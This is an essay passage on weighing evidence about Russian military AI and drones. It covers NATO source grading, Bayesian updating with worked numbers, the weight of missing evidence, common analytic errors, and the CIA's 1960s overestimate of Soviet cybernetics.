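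7. State a confidence and what would change it. For Svod this might read: "Fairly confident that some units in every grouping use part of it; little confidence that it speeds up strikes. Timings from Ukrainian units under fire, or complaints from several Russian ones, would change this." A verdict such as "doubtful" gives nobody a way to find out later whether it was right.

### Grading the source and the information

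Intelligence services record such judgements as a letter for the source and a number for the information. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces NATO's January 2003 definitions.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
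| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The rules are stricter than the labels suggest. A report gets a 1 only if it certainly has a different origin from what was already known. It gets a 2 if its independence is uncertain but earlier reports make its content likely. A 5 is for information that flatly contradicts earlier reports or an established pattern. An F means nobody has used the source before and is not a criticism of it.

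In May 2018 the defence ministry said in one sentence that the Uran-9 had been in Syria and had proved itself there. Judging by the cases here, the ministry rates a D when it praises its own weapons. The first claim now rates a 1, because photographs and Anisimov's list of the robot's faults both confirm it. Anisimov worked for the same ministry, but his list clearly didn't come from its press office. The second claim rates a 5, because his findings contradict it. The sentence therefore gets both D1 and D5. In May 2018, before Western readers knew of Anisimov's paper, the second claim would have rated a 3.

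HUR, which described the V2U in June 2025, is a better source, perhaps a B. Its list of parts rates a 2. Beskrestnov had already described the drone, but his account may not be independent, because he advises Ukraine's president and may have seen some of the same wrecks. HUR's claim that the drone chooses its own targets rates a 3 because it fits the parts but lacks separate confirmation.

So the ministry's claim, graded D1, is a safer basis for belief than HUR's, graded B3. People find such mixed codes difficult and tend to assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, although Dragos says the letter and the number must be judged independently. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains judged combinations of the grades in two different ways, and about a third of their answers were inconsistent or ambiguous. The code also leaves out the source's interest and the possibility that HUR is better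 at identifying circuit boards than at working out what software does, but a few words beside the code can cover both.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. To apply it, an analyst converts the probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the example below, all the numbers are illustrative, and the claim is only that the army is using a certain drone.

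| What the reader knows | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| One announcement, 1.5 times likelier if the claim is true | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| The same announcement in three outlets, wrongly treated as independent | 0.25 × 1.5³ = 0.84 | 46% |
| One announcement, then wreckage 25 times likelier if the claim is true | 0.375 × 25 = 9.4 | 90% |

If a ministry announced 60 per cent of the systems it uses and 40 per cent of those it doesn't, the likelihood ratio for an announcement would be 1.5. If it announced both equally often, an announcement would be no evidence that a system is in use. If it hid working weapons so often that it announced them less than the others, the ratio would fall below 1, and an announcement would be a reason to doubt that the system is in use.

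The triple-counting mistake in the third row is easy to make because three articles in three languages feel like three pieces of evidence. It raises a reader's estimate from "unlikely" to "about even" without any new information.

The wreckage affects the estimate most, but its ratio is also a judgement. Suppose wreckage would turn up 50 per cent of the time if the drone were in use, and 2 per cent of the time, through a mistake or a hoax, if it were not. The ratio is then 25. A reader who puts the chance of a mistake or a hoax at 10 per cent gets a ratio of 5, and ends at 65 per cent instead of 90. The 90 per cent is only the probability that the drone is in use. Whether it works well or picks its own targets needs a separate calculation with different evidence.

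### When silence counts

Missing evidence counts against a claim only as far as the evidence should have appeared by now. Suppose a reader starts at 50 per cent, and a real system would have left visible traces nine times out of ten. If a proper search finds nothing, the probability drops to about 9 per cent. If a real system would have left traces only one time in five, the same empty search lowers it only to 44 per cent. (Both figures assume that a false claim leaves no traces at all.)

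CNA's failure to find AI on the battlefield in 2022 is weak evidence that it was absent, since a neural network isn't visible from the outside of a drone. The missing footage of the Uran-9 in Syria is stronger evidence, but only that the Uran-9 did not succeed there, since the ministry would have shown a success and had reason to hide a failure.

Bendett often said "we haven't seen" in his 2020 talk, but what he hadn't seen was better evidence in some cases than in others. He had not seen a signed export contract for a Russian drone or ground robot. Russia wanted customers and would have advertised its first contract, so the lack of an announcement was good evidence that there wasn't one. He had also seen no announcement of joint Russian and Chinese work on military AI, but this was weaker evidence because the two governments might well have kept such work secret.

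A missing record is even weaker evidence if nobody has looked for one, or if the reader has searched only in English. In 2019, a Russian state company with no record of a purchase had probably not made one through the public system. But since March 2022, companies under sanctions have been allowed to hide their purchases, so an empty search result now proves almost nothing.

### How the method goes wrong

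Language is the most basic risk, even in good sources. The CNAS transcript turns loitering munitions into "lawyering ammunition", which is an obvious error. It also places a Russian underwater drone test off the "Port of Tarsus". Bendett surely said Tartus, the Russian naval base in Syria. Tarsus is in Turkey, so a hurried reader could report that Russia tested a weapon in the waters of a NATO member.

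Telegram gives a lopsided picture no matter how many channels an analyst follows, even the more than 150 that Bondar followed. The people who post have a phone signal, some free time and usually something to sell, raise money for or complain about. Units with strict commanders or secret equipment are mostly absent. Channels also forward each other's posts, so a larger collection can repeat the same stories without adding accounts from more soldiers.

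Planted material is harder to guard against. The readable files from Zaporizhzhia were very useful to investigators, but a readable module would also be an easy way to mislead them. Nothing suggests that Russia did this. The best guide to whether evidence is genuine is how much work it would take to fake. Anyone can fake one file or document, but faking months of wreckage from different places, with matching parts and a plausible history of changes, would take a great deal of work for a modest deception.

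#### What journals can and cannot show

Readers of Russian military journals can easily mistake aims for facts. Puranen and Kukkola show both the value and the limits of these journals for an analyst. They collected Russian military articles from January 2014 to October 2024, sorted the references to AI into themes, and condensed them into seven "core assumptions". Russian military writers expect AI to improve command, fill the battlefield with robots and offer a cheap way to counter stronger opponents. They also expect it to help determine which side has better information, transform military power, unsettle nuclear deterrence and affect Russia's sovereignty. Compared with Chinese writers, they give AI more of a supporting role in command and see it more as a threat than an opportunity.

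This is good evidence of what educated officers think. But when Puranen and Kukkola summarise the journals, they write that AI "changes" how armies handle command, air defence and electronic warfare, and a quick reader could take the present tense for a description of the Russian army. They also cite two articles, from 2021 and 2023, for the claim that AI might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. The range is so wide, with no stated measure of effectiveness, that it looks more like a guess than a test result, and the later article may have taken it from the earlier one. Their sources from 2021 and 2023 put autonomous combat robots 10 to 15 years away, about as far off as Anisimov forecast in 2018. Since the date keeps receding, writers are probably repeating the forecast out of habit.

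Puranen and Kukkola warn that these debates do not entirely match how the armed forces prepare for war. Despite the futuristic articles, the military kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Puranen and Kukkola's collection of articles also ends four months before the V2U's first known use in combat. In December 2025 they described AI as "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" of the war in Ukraine. "Emerging" was fair, but HUR had published the contents of a V2U six months earlier. The journals had not discussed the drone, so even a careful reading of them would not have revealed it.

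#### Ukrainian sources, and too much doubt

Nearly all the physical evidence on drones comes through Ukrainian sources. HUR, Beskrestnov, Militarnyi and Molfar are not four independent sources, since Molfar attributes its reports of self-targeting weapons to Ukrainian intelligence. The wording of Ukrainian reports also needs checking. For example, Zakharchenko's article on the Molniya has two headlines, and only one mentions "mass use".

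Ukrainian interests don't all favour the same kind of exaggeration, though. Kontur, a Ukrainian group with a sanctions programme, studied 106 Russian AI companies in *Russia's AI industry fuels the war* (October 2026). The study argues that these companies serve the war and depend on imported chips. A case for sanctions needs both claims, because there is little point in cutting off an industry that is harmless or can manage without imports. Kontur therefore has a reason to exaggerate both Russia's strength and its weakness. Readers can test its findings by looking up individual companies, rather than by subtracting a fixed amount for bias.

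The opposite mistake is to dismiss every official claim. A reader who has seen through the claims about the Uran-9, Marker and the KUB-BLA may start each new case at 1 per cent instead of 20. With the numbers used above, the announcement and the wreckage together would then raise the probability to only 27 per cent, the same figure that a reader starting at 20 per cent would reach from the announcement alone. A reader who had dismissed Russia's drone plans in 2012 as more boasting would have been badly wrong. By Bendett's figures, the fleet grew from about 140 aircraft that year to over 2,000 in 2020, and Russian forces in Syria flew more sorties with drones than with crewed aircraft.

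### The cybernetics scare

American analysts made several of these mistakes in the 1960s. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, became fashionable in the Soviet Union after Stalin, and in 1961 the Communist Party wrote it into its programme. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch writes that CIA analysts apparently confused the scientists' enthusiasm with government policy. But Soviet officials were sceptical of a computerised economy, which threatened their own power, and they delayed the idea until it was abandoned. In October 1962 John Ford, who led the CIA's work on the subject, warned Robert Kennedy and other senior officials of a serious threat. Days later Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to the president, wrote that "we are finished" if America kept neglecting cybernetics.

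The Moscow institute that was supposed to design the computerised economy received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, could find only one modern automated plant, a champagne bottling plant, when he went to see Soviet automation in 1964.

The CIA's own reports were more careful than this suggests. *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, a 1964 CIA report, relied chiefly on open Soviet publications. It judged that Soviet research on search, pattern recognition and learning compared favourably with American work, and that research on machine planning was at a very early stage. Publications are a reasonable basis for judging a country's research. The problems began with judgements about what the country had built, for which publications are a poor basis.

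The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted more than 100 new computer centres and noted that some "may become" part of a national network, which was still at an early stage. Its caution about the network was justified, but the count was misleading because, according to Baltic Worlds, a Soviet "computer centre" rarely had more than one machine and had no connection to any other. The CIA summary also reports that six new institutes had roughly doubled the number devoted to cybernetics, but a few pages later it shows that the ones in Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computer centres.

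Kennedy had asked Wiesner for a panel of outside experts, who were not impressed. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought all the Soviet work on mathematical planning amounted to no more than American companies were doing for themselves. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who took part in the panel's work, recalled that they reported the CIA's document to be "a fairy story". He said that if they had called the Soviet project dangerous, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. Because the experts had a strong interest in believing the threat, their disbelief is the best evidence in the affair.
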